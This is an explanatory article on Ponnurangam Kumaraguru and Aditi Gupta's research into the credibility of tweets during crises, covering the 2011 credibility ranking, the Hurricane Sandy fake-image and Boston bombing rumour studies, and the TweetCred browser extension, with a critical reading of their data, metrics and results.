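# Ponnurangam Kumaraguru's research on the credibility of tweets during crises, including TweetCred

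## First attempts to rank tweets by credibility, 2011 to 2012

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, known as PK, is an Indian computer scientist who has worked on online security, social media and, more recently, safe and responsible AI. Between 2011 and 2015, at the Indraprast​ha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi, he and his doctoral student Aditi Gupta studied false content on Twitter during disasters and attacks. They wanted to know whether a program could identify trustworthy tweets, and the work led to TweetCred, a browser extension that scored each tweet's credibility. Both researchers belonged to Precog, the research group Kumaraguru founded and still runs. He is now a professor of computer science at IIIT Hyderabad. Precog's *PK's Bio* also lists him as a visiting scientist at the Anusandhan National Research Foundation, a government body, and as President of ACM India, the Indian arm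 of the Association for Computing Machinery.

In 2011 and 2012, Twitter (now X) carried public messages, called tweets, of at most 140 characters. An account's followers are the users who subscribe to its tweets. Users can also retweet, or repost someone else's tweet to their own followers, so a message can travel far beyond its author's audience. A blue tick marked accounts whose identity Twitter had verified, and a list of trending topics showed the most popular words and hashtags. Researchers obtained tweets through Twitter's API, an interface for programs. *Designing and Evaluating Techniques to Mitigate Misinformation Spread on Microblogging Web Services*, Gupta's doctoral thesis (2015), describes the two main routes. The streaming API delivered matching tweets live, while the search API reached back seven days or 1,500 tweets, whichever was less. Researchers who wanted tweets from the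 first hours of a disaster had to be collecting already, and Precog collected tweets round the clock.

### Belief and truth

Gupta and Kumaraguru used the Oxford dictionary's definition of credibility as "the quality of being trusted and believed in". By this definition, a tweet is credible if a reader would believe the information in it, whether or not it is true. The Mumbai attack of 13 July 2011, when three bombs exploded within minutes of each other, provides examples of both false information that readers would believe and true information that they would not.

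After the blasts, about 2,000 tweets and retweets carried an appeal for blood donors that Gupta traced to a single user. People believed it, and many went to the hospitals named in the tweets, but staff sent them home because the blood banks had enough. Others tweeted that the bombs had gone off on the birthday of Ajmal Kasab, the only surviving gunman of the 2008 attack on the city. CIOL's *Kasab 'connect' galvanizes online users* (2011) dismissed this as a hoax, and Gupta's thesis also treats it as false news. Yet India TV's *Mumbai Blasts Carried Out On Kasab's Birthday* (2011) carried an agency report that census officials, relying on the prison's file, had entered his date of birth as 13 July 1987. Outlook India published a statement by Kasab that gives the same date of birth. The date was therefore probably right, but neither document supports the suggestion in some tweets that the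 bombers chose it on purpose.

Gupta and Kumaraguru (2012) studied the same bombings in an early report from the group, *Twitter explodes with activity in mumbai blasts!*, and concluded that most of the content came from users without large followings. According to the thesis, 51,633 users posted 100,075 tweets about the blasts over three days, and the first tweet came five minutes after the last explosion. Accounts with many followers posted little, but other users retweeted them heavily. Among the 500 most active posters, the top 50 had more than 9,000 followers on average, and the average dropped sharply after that.

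Gupta and Kumaraguru assumed, without testing it, that a large following was a rough sign of reliability. Most Twitter users have few followers, so the result may describe Twitter in general as much as Twitter in a crisis. It still mattered, because people searching for news of the blasts would mostly have been reading tweets from strangers. Well-known accounts could do some good when they were used. iRevolutions' *Analyzing Tweets Posted During Mumbai Terrorist Attacks* notes that the broadcaster NDTV, with over half a million followers, used its account to deny rumours of further bombs, which had spread through more than 500 tweets and retweets.

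### From topics to single tweets

The existing automatic method for judging credibility came from Carlos Castillo, Marcelo Mendoza and Barbara Poblete, who published *Information Credibility on Twitter* in 2011. They trained a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of yes-or-no tests, on topics that people had labelled. Its precision (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of actual positives it found) were both between 70% and 80%. The tree classified whole trending topics, and Gupta objected that an earthquake may be real while a particular tweet about it gives the wrong magnitude.

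Gupta and Kumaraguru, in *@Twitter Credibility Ranking of Tweets on Events #breakingnews*, therefore set out to rank single tweets. The published version, *Credibility ranking of tweets during high impact events* (2012), appeared at a workshop on privacy and security in social media in April 2012. Their program asked Twitter for its trending topics every three hours from 12 July to 30 August 2011 and gathered 35.7 million tweets from 6.9 million users. Out of 3,586 trending topics they put together 14 events, each with at least 25,000 tweets and at least 24 hours on the trending list. Seven were crises:

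- the riots in England (the largest event, with 542,685 tweets)
- the fighting in Libya
- an earthquake in Virginia
- the downgrading of US government debt
- Hurricane Irene
- a fatal stage accident at the Indiana State Fair
- the Mumbai blasts

The other seven were ordinary news, such as Steve Jobs's resignation from Apple and Google's purchase of Motorola Mobility. One of these was a rumour that the Muppets Bert and Ernie were gay. It is hard to say what a "credible" tweet about it would be, because a tweet could accurately report that the rumour existed or repeat it as fact.

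Gupta and Kumaraguru drew 500 tweets at random from each event, 7,000 in all, and three annotators labelled every tweet. The annotators had a short description of the event, two links to news articles and the definition of credibility. If a tweet contained information about the event, they marked the information as definitely credible, seemingly credible, definitely incredible or impossible to decide. Otherwise they marked the tweet as related but uninformative, or as unrelated, which the study counts as spam. Each tweet received the label that most of its annotators chose. Gupta and Kumaraguru dropped tweets that annotators had skipped or that all three had labelled differently, which left 5,578.

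The researchers checked the labels with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently several raters' scores rise and fall together. They got 0.748 and considered anything above 0.7 good. That figure covers all the labels together, so easy agreement that an advertisement is spam raises it without showing that the annotators also agreed on which tweets to believe. Tweets that received a different label from each of the three annotators, presumably among the hardest to judge, had been removed from the training data. The annotators also had access to news reports, so their labels are probably somewhat closer to the truth than a reader's first impression during the event.

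iRevolutions' *Ranking Credibility of Tweets* (2012) passed on the headline results: 30% of tweets about an event contained information about it, 17% contained credible information and 14% were spam. About half were reactions and opinions with no information. The 17% is shaky. Gupta and Kumaraguru also report the credible share separately as 20% for crises and 30% for other news, and no average of those two numbers can come to 17%. In a later table of the thesis the 17% belongs to "definitely credible" alone, but the earlier paper's figures for that label are 13% and 12%. What survives the confusion is that most tweets about a major event told the reader nothing about it.

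### How the ranking worked

The program represented each tweet as a list of features, meaning measurable properties of the message and its author. Message features included length, the number of different characters, hashtags, links, swear words, emoticons, positive and negative words, and the number of retweets. Author features included the account's age, its number of followers and past tweets, and whether Twitter had verified it. Gupta and Kumaraguru left out the meaning of the text, so the program could not check a claim about a fourth bomb.

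In the thesis, Gupta adds a regression to estimate which features go with a credible label. Tweets with links or more distinct characters were more likely to have one, while tweets with swear words or pronouns were less likely. Her sensible explanation is that swear words and pronouns mark a personal reaction rather than a report. But she compared credible tweets with all the others, which were mostly chatter and spam and included few that annotators actively disbelieved. The program may therefore have learned to distinguish news-like sentences from outbursts, which would not necessarily help it distinguish a true report from a well-written false one.

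For the ranking itself they used SVM-rank, an algorithm by Thorsten Joachims that learns from pairs. Write x for a tweet's list of feature values. The algorithm looks for a list of weights w such that, whenever the annotators placed tweet a above tweet b, the weighted sum w·x of tweet a exceeds that of tweet b by at least 1. No weights will satisfy every pair, so each pair may have a shortfall ξ, and the algorithm minimises

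½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ

where the constant C sets how heavily the shortfalls count. A new tweet then receives the score w·x, and sorting by score gives the ranking.

They tested by four-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the labelled data into four parts, training on three, testing on the fourth, and rotating. They do not state whether tweets about the same event could land in both the training and the test parts. If they could, the results show how well the method works on events it has partly seen, which is easier than the task that a new disaster would set. (Gupta and her later co-authors did try the 2011 data on events of 2013.)

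A second step then reordered the top of the list. The program took the 50 highest-ranked tweets for an event, removed links, user names and filler words such as "the", and found the ten commonest words that were left. It then scored each of the 50 tweets by its similarity to those ten words, using a standard formula from search engines called BM25:

BM25 = Σ IDF(q) · tf(q)·(k₁ + 1) / [tf(q) + k₁·(1 − b + b·L/L̄)]

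The sum runs over the ten words q. tf(q) is the number of times the word occurs in the tweet, L is the tweet's length, L̄ is the average length, and the constants k₁ and b have their usual values of 1.2 and 0.75. The factor IDF(q) is log[(N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)], where N is the number of tweets and n is the number that contain the word, so rarer words count more. Because a word seldom occurs twice in 140 characters, the formula comes close to counting how many of the ten words a tweet contains, with higher scores for rarer words and shorter tweets.

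### Measuring the result

Gupta and Kumaraguru measured the order of the top 25 tweets with NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each tweet has a value on the annotators' scale: 4 for credible, 3 for maybe credible, 2 for incredible, 1 for related but without information, 0 for spam. The first n tweets of a list then have the total

DCG@n = Σ (2^label − 1) / log₂(1 + i)

where i is the tweet's position. The numerator makes a credible tweet worth 15 points, a maybe credible one 7, an incredible one 3 and an uninformative one 1. The denominator grows down the list, so a good tweet counts for less the lower it stands. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

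Take three tweets that a program has ordered 2, 4, 1, with the disbelieved tweet wrongly on top:

| Position | Divisor | Program's order (2, 4, 1) | Best order (4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 / 1.00 = 3.00 | 15 / 1.00 = 15.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 15 / 1.58 = 9.46 | 3 / 1.58 = 1.89 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1 / 2.00 = 0.50 | 1 / 2.00 = 0.50 |
| DCG | | 12.96 | 17.39 |

The NDCG is 12.96 / 17.39, or 0.75. In the best order, the tweet that annotators definitely disbelieved ranks above the harmless one without information. Anyone using the ranking to avoid rumours would surely want the reverse. Because the scale puts information before belief, a ranking can score well while placing disbelieved claims above ordinary comments.

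Showing the newest tweets first, as Twitter's search then did, gave an average NDCG of 0.37 for the top 25. Gupta reports an average of 0.73 after SVM-rank and the reordering by common words. Message and author features together did significantly better than message features alone, and the method did better on crises than on other news. The improvement over newest-first order is large, but that order is easy to beat because it ignores whether tweets contain any information. A ranking that only moved spam and chatter lower would also have beaten it, and Gupta and Kumaraguru did not compare their method with one.

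Reordering tweets by common words could also move rumours up the ranking, because people repeat those too. The Mumbai appeal for blood shows how this might happen. One copy read "Bombay Hospital Blood Bank is in need of B+, B-, O+ blood groups", followed by a request to donate. It contains no swearing, smileys or personal pronouns, so the features give little reason to rank it low. If a few dozen copies reached the top 50, "blood", "hospital" and "donate" could easily be among the ten most common words, and every copy would then move up because it resembled the others. Gupta and Kumaraguru did not report how the reordering affected false or disbelieved tweets. If the annotators believed the appeal, NDCG would not have revealed the problem, because the appeal would carry a label of 4 and ranking it highly would count as a success.

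## False images after Hurricane Sandy and rumours after the Boston bombing, 2012 to 2013

In 2011, annotators had judged whether they would believe a tweet. In its next two studies, the group assessed whether the content was true, using press reports and its own checks. Gupta and Kumaraguru carried out both studies with Hemank Lamba, a former student of their institute who had joined IBM Research in Delhi. They used "fake content" to cover false rumours, false or miscaptioned images and fraudulent appeals, whatever the poster's intent.

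### Eight false pictures

Hurricane Sandy struck the East Coast on 29 October 2012 and killed 109 people in the United States, by NBC's count. Fake pictures on Twitter showed a shark in a flooded New Jersey street and a storm over the New York skyline. In *Faking Sandy*, a workshop paper at the May 2013 WWW conference, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues studied how such pictures spread and whether a program could identify the tweets that shared them.

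Gupta and her co-authors began with 1.78 million tweets about the hurricane, posted by 1.17 million users between 20 October and 1 November. This was a small part of the traffic. A separate study, *Tweet, but Verify* (2013), used the same two search words, "sandy" and "hurricane", and reports 14.9 million tweets in four days. Gupta and her co-authors took lists of fake and genuine pictures from the press, mainly the Guardian, and searched their data for the pictures' web addresses. They found eight fake images in 10,350 tweets from 10,215 users, and genuine images in 5,767 tweets from 5,678 users.

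The search covered only listed pictures, and several of the lists were collections of fakes, so these totals do not show that fakes outnumbered genuine pictures on Twitter. Burgess, Vis and Bruns, writing for the Guardian's Data Blog, started instead from the 50 images that people tweeted most under #sandy in the four hours around landfall. Those images appeared in 19,447 tweets. Only two of the images were fake, and they accounted for 2,854 of the tweets, or about 15%, compared with 64% in the *Faking Sandy* data.

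About 86% of the tweets with fake images were retweets, and the search method probably inflated that share. Gupta explains in her thesis that each "image" in the study is one web address, which spreads when someone retweets a tweet or copies its link. Anyone who saved the shark picture and uploaded it again created a new address, which the search would have missed unless it was also on a list. Burgess and colleagues found the best-known shark picture at several addresses.

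### Thirty authors, thousands of retweeters

Gupta and colleagues wrote that the top 30 users "resulted in 90% of the retweets", which must mean that other people were retweeting those users' posts. The blog iRevolution took it to mean that the 30 had posted 90% of the retweets themselves, or about 8,000 tweets. That is impossible, because each of the 10,215 users posted at least one of the 10,350 tweets. Only 135 tweets are left over, so any 30 users can have posted at most 165 in total.

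Even on that reading, the figure may exaggerate their part. Twitter's API identifies only the retweeter and the original author, not anyone in between, as *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out. Suppose Ana posts the shark, Ben follows Ana and retweets it, and Carla, who follows only Ben, retweets it from him. The data show Carla retweeting Ana, without recording that the tweet reached her through Ben.

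In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can matter. They reconstructed likely chains of retweets in a different set of Twitter data and ranked users by the number of retweets they had prompted. The correlation between this ranking and the one from the raw data was only 0.19 to 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. Influence was also spread across many more accounts in the reconstructed chains than in the raw data, where a few accounts held most of it.

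The missing links also affect another Sandy finding. Gupta and colleagues downloaded the follower lists of all 10,215 users and compared them with the retweet network. Of the 10,508 links in the retweet network, 1,215 matched a follower link, which they report as an 11% overlap. They concluded that in a crisis people retweet what they find through search or trending topics, whether or not they follow the author. But Carla saw the shark because she follows Ben, and her retweet would still be counted as evidence that following has little influence on what people retweet.

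The 11% is therefore better read as a minimum, and the published numbers do not show how much higher the true figure is. (The 10,508 links also exceed the roughly 8,900 retweets, so the network probably includes something else, perhaps replies.) The researchers could have made a better estimate from their data by checking whether each retweeter followed anyone who had tweeted the same picture earlier.

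They also attributed the sudden rise in fake pictures about 12 hours after the first one appeared to a few users. The rise came between 21:00 and 22:00 GMT on 29 October, in the early evening in New York and two or three hours before the hurricane made landfall. A growing audience for any picture of the storm could explain much of the rise.

### The 97% classifier

The researchers gave their program only features of the tweet and of the user who posted it, much like those in the 2011 ranking, because analysing the pictures themselves would have taken too much time and computing. They picked 5,767 of the fake-image tweets at random to match the 5,767 genuine ones, so random guessing would be right half the time. They then used ten-fold cross-validation to test two standard methods, a decision tree and naive Bayes, which treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities.

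| Features used | Accuracy of decision tree | Accuracy of naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 97.65% | 91.97% |
| User only | 53.24% | 56.32% |
| Tweet and user | 96.65% | 91.52% |

The 97.65% is unreliable because so many of the tweets are copies. Suppose 1,000 users retweet one tweet about the shark. In each round of the test, about 900 copies fall into the training data and 100 into the test data, all with the same length, punctuation and pronouns. A decision tree can classify those 100 correctly just by learning that a tweet of 87 characters with one question mark is fake. That rule would not help it detect tweets about a ninth fake picture. Gupta lists the five most important features as tweet length, question marks, positive words, exclamation marks and pronouns, which are all identical across copies.

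Duplication may also explain why the user features did so badly. Nearly every retweet comes from a different account, so follower counts and account ages vary between copies, and the program could not rely on them to recognise duplicates. Because the duplicates helped only the tweet features, the comparison cannot establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that tweet features are much better than user features at separating fake from real.

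They partly conceded the problem, writing that the high accuracy "may be attributed to the similar nature of many tweets". They still presented the result as a proof of concept. *Analyzing and Measuring the Spread of Fake Content on Twitter*, a short summary of both studies by Gupta, Lamba and colleagues, repeated the table without the caveat. A fairer test would train the program on tweets about some pictures and test it on tweets about others. Testing on a different disaster, as later researchers did, is harder still.

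Duplicates caused a similar problem in a project that sorted disaster photographs by the damage they showed. *Automatic Image Filtering on Social Networks Using Deep Learning and Perceptual Hashing* (2017) reports that a filter marked 1,178 of 6,000 labelled images as duplicates, and that all the performance scores fell after these were removed. It describes the earlier scores as "artificially high but unreliable". The problem was probably far worse in the Sandy data, where 86% of the tweets sharing fake images were retweets.

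Some readers also mistook the program for an image detector. *Fake News Identification on Twitter with Hybrid CNN and RNN Models* (2018) describes the Sandy work as an examination of more than 10,000 images, but there were eight fake images in 10,350 tweets, and the program never processed the images.

### Twenty tweets from Boston

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring 264. Gupta, Lamba and Kumaraguru presented their study of the tweets that followed, *$1.00 per RT #BostonMarathon #PrayForBoston*, at the eCrime Research Summit that year. It covered 7.9 million tweets from 3.7 million users. They began collecting tweets 45 minutes after the blasts. Twitter's data include the original tweet with every retweet, so they could recover earlier tweets that people retweeted later, but not those that nobody retweeted after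 collection began.

The researchers labelled only the 20 most retweeted tweets as true, fake or neither. These had 453,954 retweets, 6% of the data. Gupta reports that, counting every retweet separately, 29% were fake, 20% true and 51% neither.

Press reports overstated these figures. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing* applied them to all of "these millions of tweets". Hopkins's Daily Dot article, *Almost everything you read on Twitter about the Boston bombing*, mentioned the top 20 in the text, but its headline called almost everything on Twitter about the bombing a lie. Even among the top 20, about half of the retweets carried opinions or condolences, which are not lies. iRevolution's *Analyzing Fake Content on Twitter During Boston Marathon Bombings* (2013) was more accurate, applying the 29% figure to content that went viral. The known fakes make up 1.7%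 of all the tweets, but the full share could be much higher because nobody labelled the other 94% of the data.

The published split also disagrees with Gupta's own table of the 20 tweets. Adding up the retweets under each label gives:

| Label | Tweets | Retweets | Recounted share | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 6 | 130,684 | 28.8% | 29% |
| True | 7 | 116,454 | 25.7% | 20% |
| Neither | 7 | 206,816 | 45.6% | 51% |

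One tweet, with 26,884 retweets, accounts for the whole difference. The table lists it as true, but it is a tribute to the families of four people who died and seems to belong under "neither". Moving it there restores the published figures.

The table also labels as "true" an undated tweet with 12,354 retweets that cites a CNN report of an arrest. CNN mistakenly reported an arrest on 17 April, and the FBI denied it a little over an hour later, according to the Press Herald. Police arrested Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of the two bombers, on 19 April. The tweet could refer to either day, so the label may be wrong.

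The choice of tweets also affects the study's finding about timing. Gupta followed only tweets that ended among the 20 most popular of the whole period. She found that only fake tweets and tweets that were neither true nor fake circulated for the first seven or eight hours, and that confirmed information arrived later. Several of the true tweets concern the manhunt, which came days after the bombing, and an accurate police or news tweet from the first hour would not appear unless it had drawn more than 11,000 retweets.

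### How the Boston fakes grew

Three of the six fake tweets promised a donation to the victims for every retweet. Two others mourned an eight-year-old, a girl in one and a boy in the other, who had supposedly died while running the marathon. An eight-year-old did die in the bombing, but as a spectator. The sixth claimed that runners had crossed the finish line and kept running to a hospital to give blood.

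Four accounts started all six. Twitter later suspended three of them, which had 10, 249 and 297 followers. The fourth, with 73,657 followers, posted the blood-donation story. Stride Nation, a running site, reproduces the tweet and attributes it to the broadcaster NBC Sports Network. Gupta considered the tweet false but harmless, and the account remained active.

The fakes spread slowly in the first hour and then grew steeply. Gupta attributed the growth to users with large followings passing them on. Many verified accounts also shared them, which surprised her. She concluded that follower numbers and verification could not separate true tweets from fake ones in the first hours. This casts doubt on the group's earlier assumption in the Mumbai study that a large following is a rough sign of reliability.

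She then tried to predict how quickly a fake would spread from the users who were already sharing it. Each user received an impact score, the sum of five parts:

- social reputation: the logarithm of the user's follower count, divided by the highest such value, plus the number of public lists that include the user, divided by the highest such number
- global engagement: all the user's tweets, divided by the account's age in hours
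- topic engagement: the user's tweets about the event, divided by the highest such number
- likability: the number of times others marked the user's tweets as favourites, divided by the number of tweets
- credibility: 1 for a verified account, otherwise 0

In the influence score, social reputation cannot exceed 2 and verification adds at most 1, but global engagement has no upper limit. The account behind the blood-donation story had posted 7,411 tweets in a little over four years, which gives it about 0.2 for global engagement. A new account that posts five tweets in its first hour gets 5, more than the maximum of 3 that any account can get from reputation and verification together. A new spam account can therefore get a higher influence score than a broadcaster.

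Gupta divided time into half-hours and combined the scores of the users active in each one:

cumulative impact(t) = Σ impact(t − i) · e^(t − i), for i from 1 to t − 1

new users(t + 1) = α · cumulative impact(t) + β

The exponential makes each half-hour count about 2.7 times as much as the one before it, so the most recent users dominate. Linear regression gives the constants α and β that best fit the data. The average R², the share of the variation in new users that the formula accounts for, was about 0.7.

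That is a fairly close fit, but it is based on only six tweets. It may also have little to do with who the users were, because the combined score rises whenever more people are sharing a tweet, and a tweet that many people shared in the last half-hour will usually be shared by many more in the next. Gupta does not discuss whether the score predicts better than a simple count of recent sharers.

The study also looked for suspicious accounts among the 31,919 new ones that tweeted about the bombing between 15 and 20 April. Two months later, 6,073 of them (19%) had been suspended or deleted. Gupta treats these as malicious, and some clearly were. Twelve accounts with almost identical names posted the same hateful message 156 times, changing one character each time to get round Twitter's ban on repeated posts. Another account, @BostonMarathons, impersonated the race's real one. But people also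 delete accounts for ordinary reasons, and without the rate for accounts opened in a normal week, it is hard to tell how unusual 19% was. Only 69 of the 6,073 had any link to another account in the group.

### Rumours in many wordings

Starbird, Maddock and colleagues also studied the Boston bombing in a 2014 conference paper, *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*. They started with three false rumours from a set of 10.6 million tweets, searched for each by keyword, and labelled every distinct wording as misinformation, correction or other.

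| Rumour | Misinformation | Corrections | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US forces or security contractors staged the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The keyword search found many tweets that a list of top tweets leaves out. Gupta's table contains one version of the story about the girl, with 33,661 retweets, while Starbird and colleagues examined 3,275 different wordings that mentioned a girl running. The two datasets were collected separately, so their totals are not strictly comparable, but the rumour was plainly much larger than its most popular version. None of the top 20 tweets was a correction, but Starbird and colleagues could also follow the corrections, which usually lagged behind the rumours and, in the girl's case, died away while the false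 story continued.

The accusation against Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing, is not in the top 20. It was arguably the most harmful of the three rumours because it named an innocent person as a terrorist while his family was still searching for him.

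## How TweetCred scored tweets and what its users thought, 2014 to 2015

The group's earlier programs analyzed stored tweets after an event. Gupta and Kumaraguru designed TweetCred to show people credibility scores as they read. They built it with Carlos Castillo and Patrick Meier of the Qatar Computing Research Institute in Doha. Castillo had used a decision tree in 2011 to classify whole topics by credibility, and Meier wrote the blog iRevolutions. The two teams spent six months on TweetCred, according to Doha News, and released it on 27 April 2014 as a free extension for the Chrome browser. It placed a credibility score from 1 (low) to 7 (high) beside each tweet in a user's timeline.

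Gupta, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2014), in *TweetCred*, describe the system and its first three months of use. Gupta's thesis follows it to March 2015.

### Labels from six crises

The training tweets came from the Boston bombing, Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines, Cyclone Phailin in India, the Washington Navy Yard shooting, tornadoes in Oklahoma and a cold wave in North America. The team drew about 500 tweets at random from each event. Three workers on CrowdFlower, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled each tweet, and the team used the majority answer.

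The workers first decided whether each tweet contained information about the event. They found that 45% did, 40% were related but uninformative, and 15% were unrelated. They then rated the informative tweets as definitely credible (52%), seemingly credible (35%) or definitely incredible (13%). The team converted the labels into numbers from 5 to 1. The last column shows how much each counts in NDCG, the ranking-quality measure the group had used in 2011.

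| Label | Share of all tweets | Value | Points in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, definitely credible | 23% | 5 | 31 |
| Informative, seems credible | 16% | 4 | 15 |
| Informative, definitely incredible | 6% | 3 | 7 |
| Related, no information | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| Unrelated | 15% | 1 | 1 |

As in 2011, a claim that people definitely disbelieved ranks above a harmless tweet with no information. Gupta defends this in her thesis, arguing that any information about the event is better than none. The disbelieved group is also small, at six per cent of about 3,000 tweets, so the program had to learn to recognise unbelievable claims from roughly 180 examples.

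Castillo (2016) argues in *Big Crisis Data* that it is more practical to ask annotators whether a message is believable than whether it is true. Checking the truth can take a long time and a lot of background knowledge, while people judge believability quickly and every day. He also notes that agreement between annotators depends on how researchers frame the question. Gupta's thesis reports an agreement figure for the 2011 labels but not for the 2013 labels.

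All the workers lived in the United States, because the team wanted labels for tweets in English. For two of the six events, the workers were therefore judging reports from another continent. An American reading about a blocked road in eastern India can judge the tweet by little except how it is written.

### The 45 features

TweetCred had to score each tweet individually as soon as it appeared, so the team used only features it could compute from the tweet, its author's account and any link it contained.

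| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Tweet data | age in seconds, device or program that sent it, location tag |
| Simple content | number of characters, words, links and hashtags; smileys; a colon; the word "via" |
| Language | swear words, positive and negative words, pronouns |
| Author | followers, accounts followed, age of the account |
| Network | retweets, mentions of other users, whether the tweet is a reply or a retweet |
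| Links | the website's rating on Web of Trust, a reputation service; likes and dislikes of a YouTube video |

The ten weightiest features in the finished model were:

- whether the tweet contained "via"
- its number of characters
- its number of different characters
- its number of words
- whether the author's profile gave a location
- its number of retweets
- its age
- whether it contained a link
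- the author's past tweets divided by followers
- the number of accounts the author followed divided by followers

Twitter users often wrote "via" to credit a source, which may be why it came first. The instructions for labelling the Boston tweets gave a police announcement of the explosions as an example of an informative tweet, and it ends in "via" and a user name. But anyone can type "via @CNN" after a false story. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether each feature raised or lowered the score. If retweets raised it, a popular rumour would have scored higher as it spread.

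Meier announced the launch in iRevolutions' *Got TweetCred?* and wrote that the score took account of any pictures or videos in a tweet. The published list of features includes the popularity of a linked YouTube video, but nothing about what a picture shows. TweetCred would have had to score the shark picture from Hurricane Sandy by its caption, author and retweets.

### Choosing the fastest algorithm

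The team compared SVM-rank, which the group had used in 2011, with three other learning-to-rank algorithms. Coordinate Ascent adjusts one weight at a time. RankBoost and AdaRank each combine many weak rankings into a stronger one, and AdaRank directly optimizes the measure used to evaluate the ranking. The table gives each algorithm's NDCG for the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 tweets in four-fold cross-validation.

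| | AdaRank | Coordinate Ascent | RankBoost | SVM-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 0.677 | 0.536 | 0.674 | 0.395 |
| Top 50 | 0.686 | 0.519 | 0.683 | 0.492 |
| Top 75 | 0.695 | 0.752 | 0.689 | 0.619 |
| Top 100 | 0.667 | 0.761 | 0.683 | 0.722 |
| Training time | 35–40 seconds | 1 minute | 35–40 seconds | 9–10 seconds |

Gupta and colleagues call SVM-rank "a close second", which is true only of the top 100. It came last at the other three lengths.

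In the top 25 it did little better than chance. If the tweets were in random order, each position would hold a tweet worth, on average,

0.23 × 31 + 0.16 × 15 + 0.06 × 7 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.15 × 1 = 11.3 points

The best possible order fills all 25 positions with definitely credible tweets, worth 31 points each, if the test list contains that many. A list of about 110 tweets normally would. The divisors for position are the same in the best order and a random order, so they cancel, and the random order has an expected NDCG of 11.3 / 31, or 0.36. SVM-rank reached 0.395.

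Its score of 0.722 for the top 100 is harder to interpret, because the score a random order would get depends on the length of the test lists, which the team does not give. A random order would score about 0.65 on a list of 125 tweets, a quarter of one event's sample, but 0.36 on a list with at least 100 definitely credible tweets.

Gupta also compared the four sets of results with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of numbers differ. The p-value was 0.5, and she concluded that the algorithms performed equally well. But a high p-value doesn't show that groups are the same, and if she ran the test on the 16 values in the table, it could easily have missed a real difference.

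The team chose SVM-rank because it trained quickly and they planned to retrain the program on feedback from users. All four algorithms could rank tweets in about a second once trained, so the choice saved only training time, less than a minute per retraining. That would matter only if they retrained almost continuously. Meier wrote at the launch that TweetCred would become more accurate as people used it. In *TweetCred Chrome extension tells you which tweets to trust*, O'Connor quotes him as saying that feedback did not automatically update the program, but that the team would "soon" train on it. In March 2015 Gupta still described retraining as a plan for future versions.

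Retraining on feedback would have risked letting users manipulate the scores. A reader of Meier's post asked what would stop Republicans and Democrats from marking down each other's tweets in bulk, and none of the replies below the post addressed this.

### From a tweet to a score

When a user opened Twitter, TweetCred handled each tweet on the page in five steps:

1. The extension sent the tweet's ID number to the team's server.
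2. The server used the number to request the full record from Twitter's API, including details of the author that the page did not show.
3. It computed the 45 features.
4. It multiplied them by the weights that SVM-rank had learned and added up the results.
5. It converted the total to a score from 1 to 7, based on the spread of totals in the training data, and returned the score to the browser.

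The server kept each score for 15 minutes and reused it if anyone else requested the same tweet. After that it calculated a new one, since the number of retweets or followers might have changed. In the first three months, 82% of responses arrived within six seconds. Most of the delay came from Twitter's API.

The team first tried a scale from 1 to 5 on ten computer science students who used Twitter heavily. The students found it hard to tell a high score of 4 from a low score of 2, and eight of them wanted a longer scale. A seven-level scale made the differences look larger, but the labels behind the scores still had only five levels.

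### Why ordinary tweets scored low

The team did not publish the cut-off points between scores. If each score had covered one seventh of the training tweets and the program had ranked those tweets perfectly, nearly all the unrelated tweets, which made up the bottom 15%, would have received a 1. Related tweets without information would have received 2 to 4. Claims that the workers definitely disbelieved would have received 4 or 5, and only tweets they believed could have received 6 or 7.

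A message to a friend or a joke about the weather is often short, personal and without a link, like the tweets at the bottom of that scale. TweetCred would therefore tend to give it a low score even when nobody had reason to doubt it. Meier had warned that the tool was for tweets about disasters and crises, but the extension scored every tweet in the timeline.

One user asked below Meier's post why a friend's photograph of the two of them at work had received a 2. The team replied that such a tweet should get a medium score, because the friend was a valid user but not a "known" source. Tweets from known sources could also score low. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the feedback buttons with a BBC tweet that scored 6 and a Red Cross tweet that scored 1, and Meier's post showed a different tweet from the American Red Cross that scored 3.

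Gupta tested whether the labels caused the low scores by comparing a random sample of scored tweets with tweets about three events of spring 2014: the crisis in Ukraine, tornadoes in Oklahoma and Arkansas, and an earthquake in Mexico. The crisis tweets scored higher. In an early version of the TweetCred paper, which covered the first three weeks, more than 20% of crisis tweets scored 6 or 7, compared with about 8% of all tweets.

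In the early version, the team took this as a sign that crises may produce more credible information. In her thesis, Gupta took the same comparison as confirmation that TweetCred favours crisis tweets. Both could be true, and the comparison cannot distinguish between them. To do that, the team would have needed ordinary tweets that people had labelled only by whether they believed them, regardless of any connection to a crisis.

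### Did users agree with the scores?

By 31 July 2014, 1,127 Twitter users had tried TweetCred, which had scored about 5.4 million tweets. Users could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside a score, and those who disagreed could enter their own. The team received 1,273 responses from 263 people, about one for every 4,200 tweets scored.

Meier gave much higher figures. He told O'Connor that users had given feedback on more than 100,000 tweets, and an update to his launch post mentions over a million "tags". The early version of the paper reports 936 responses in the first three weeks and 1.1 million scored tweets, so Meier may have confused the program's scores with users' feedback.

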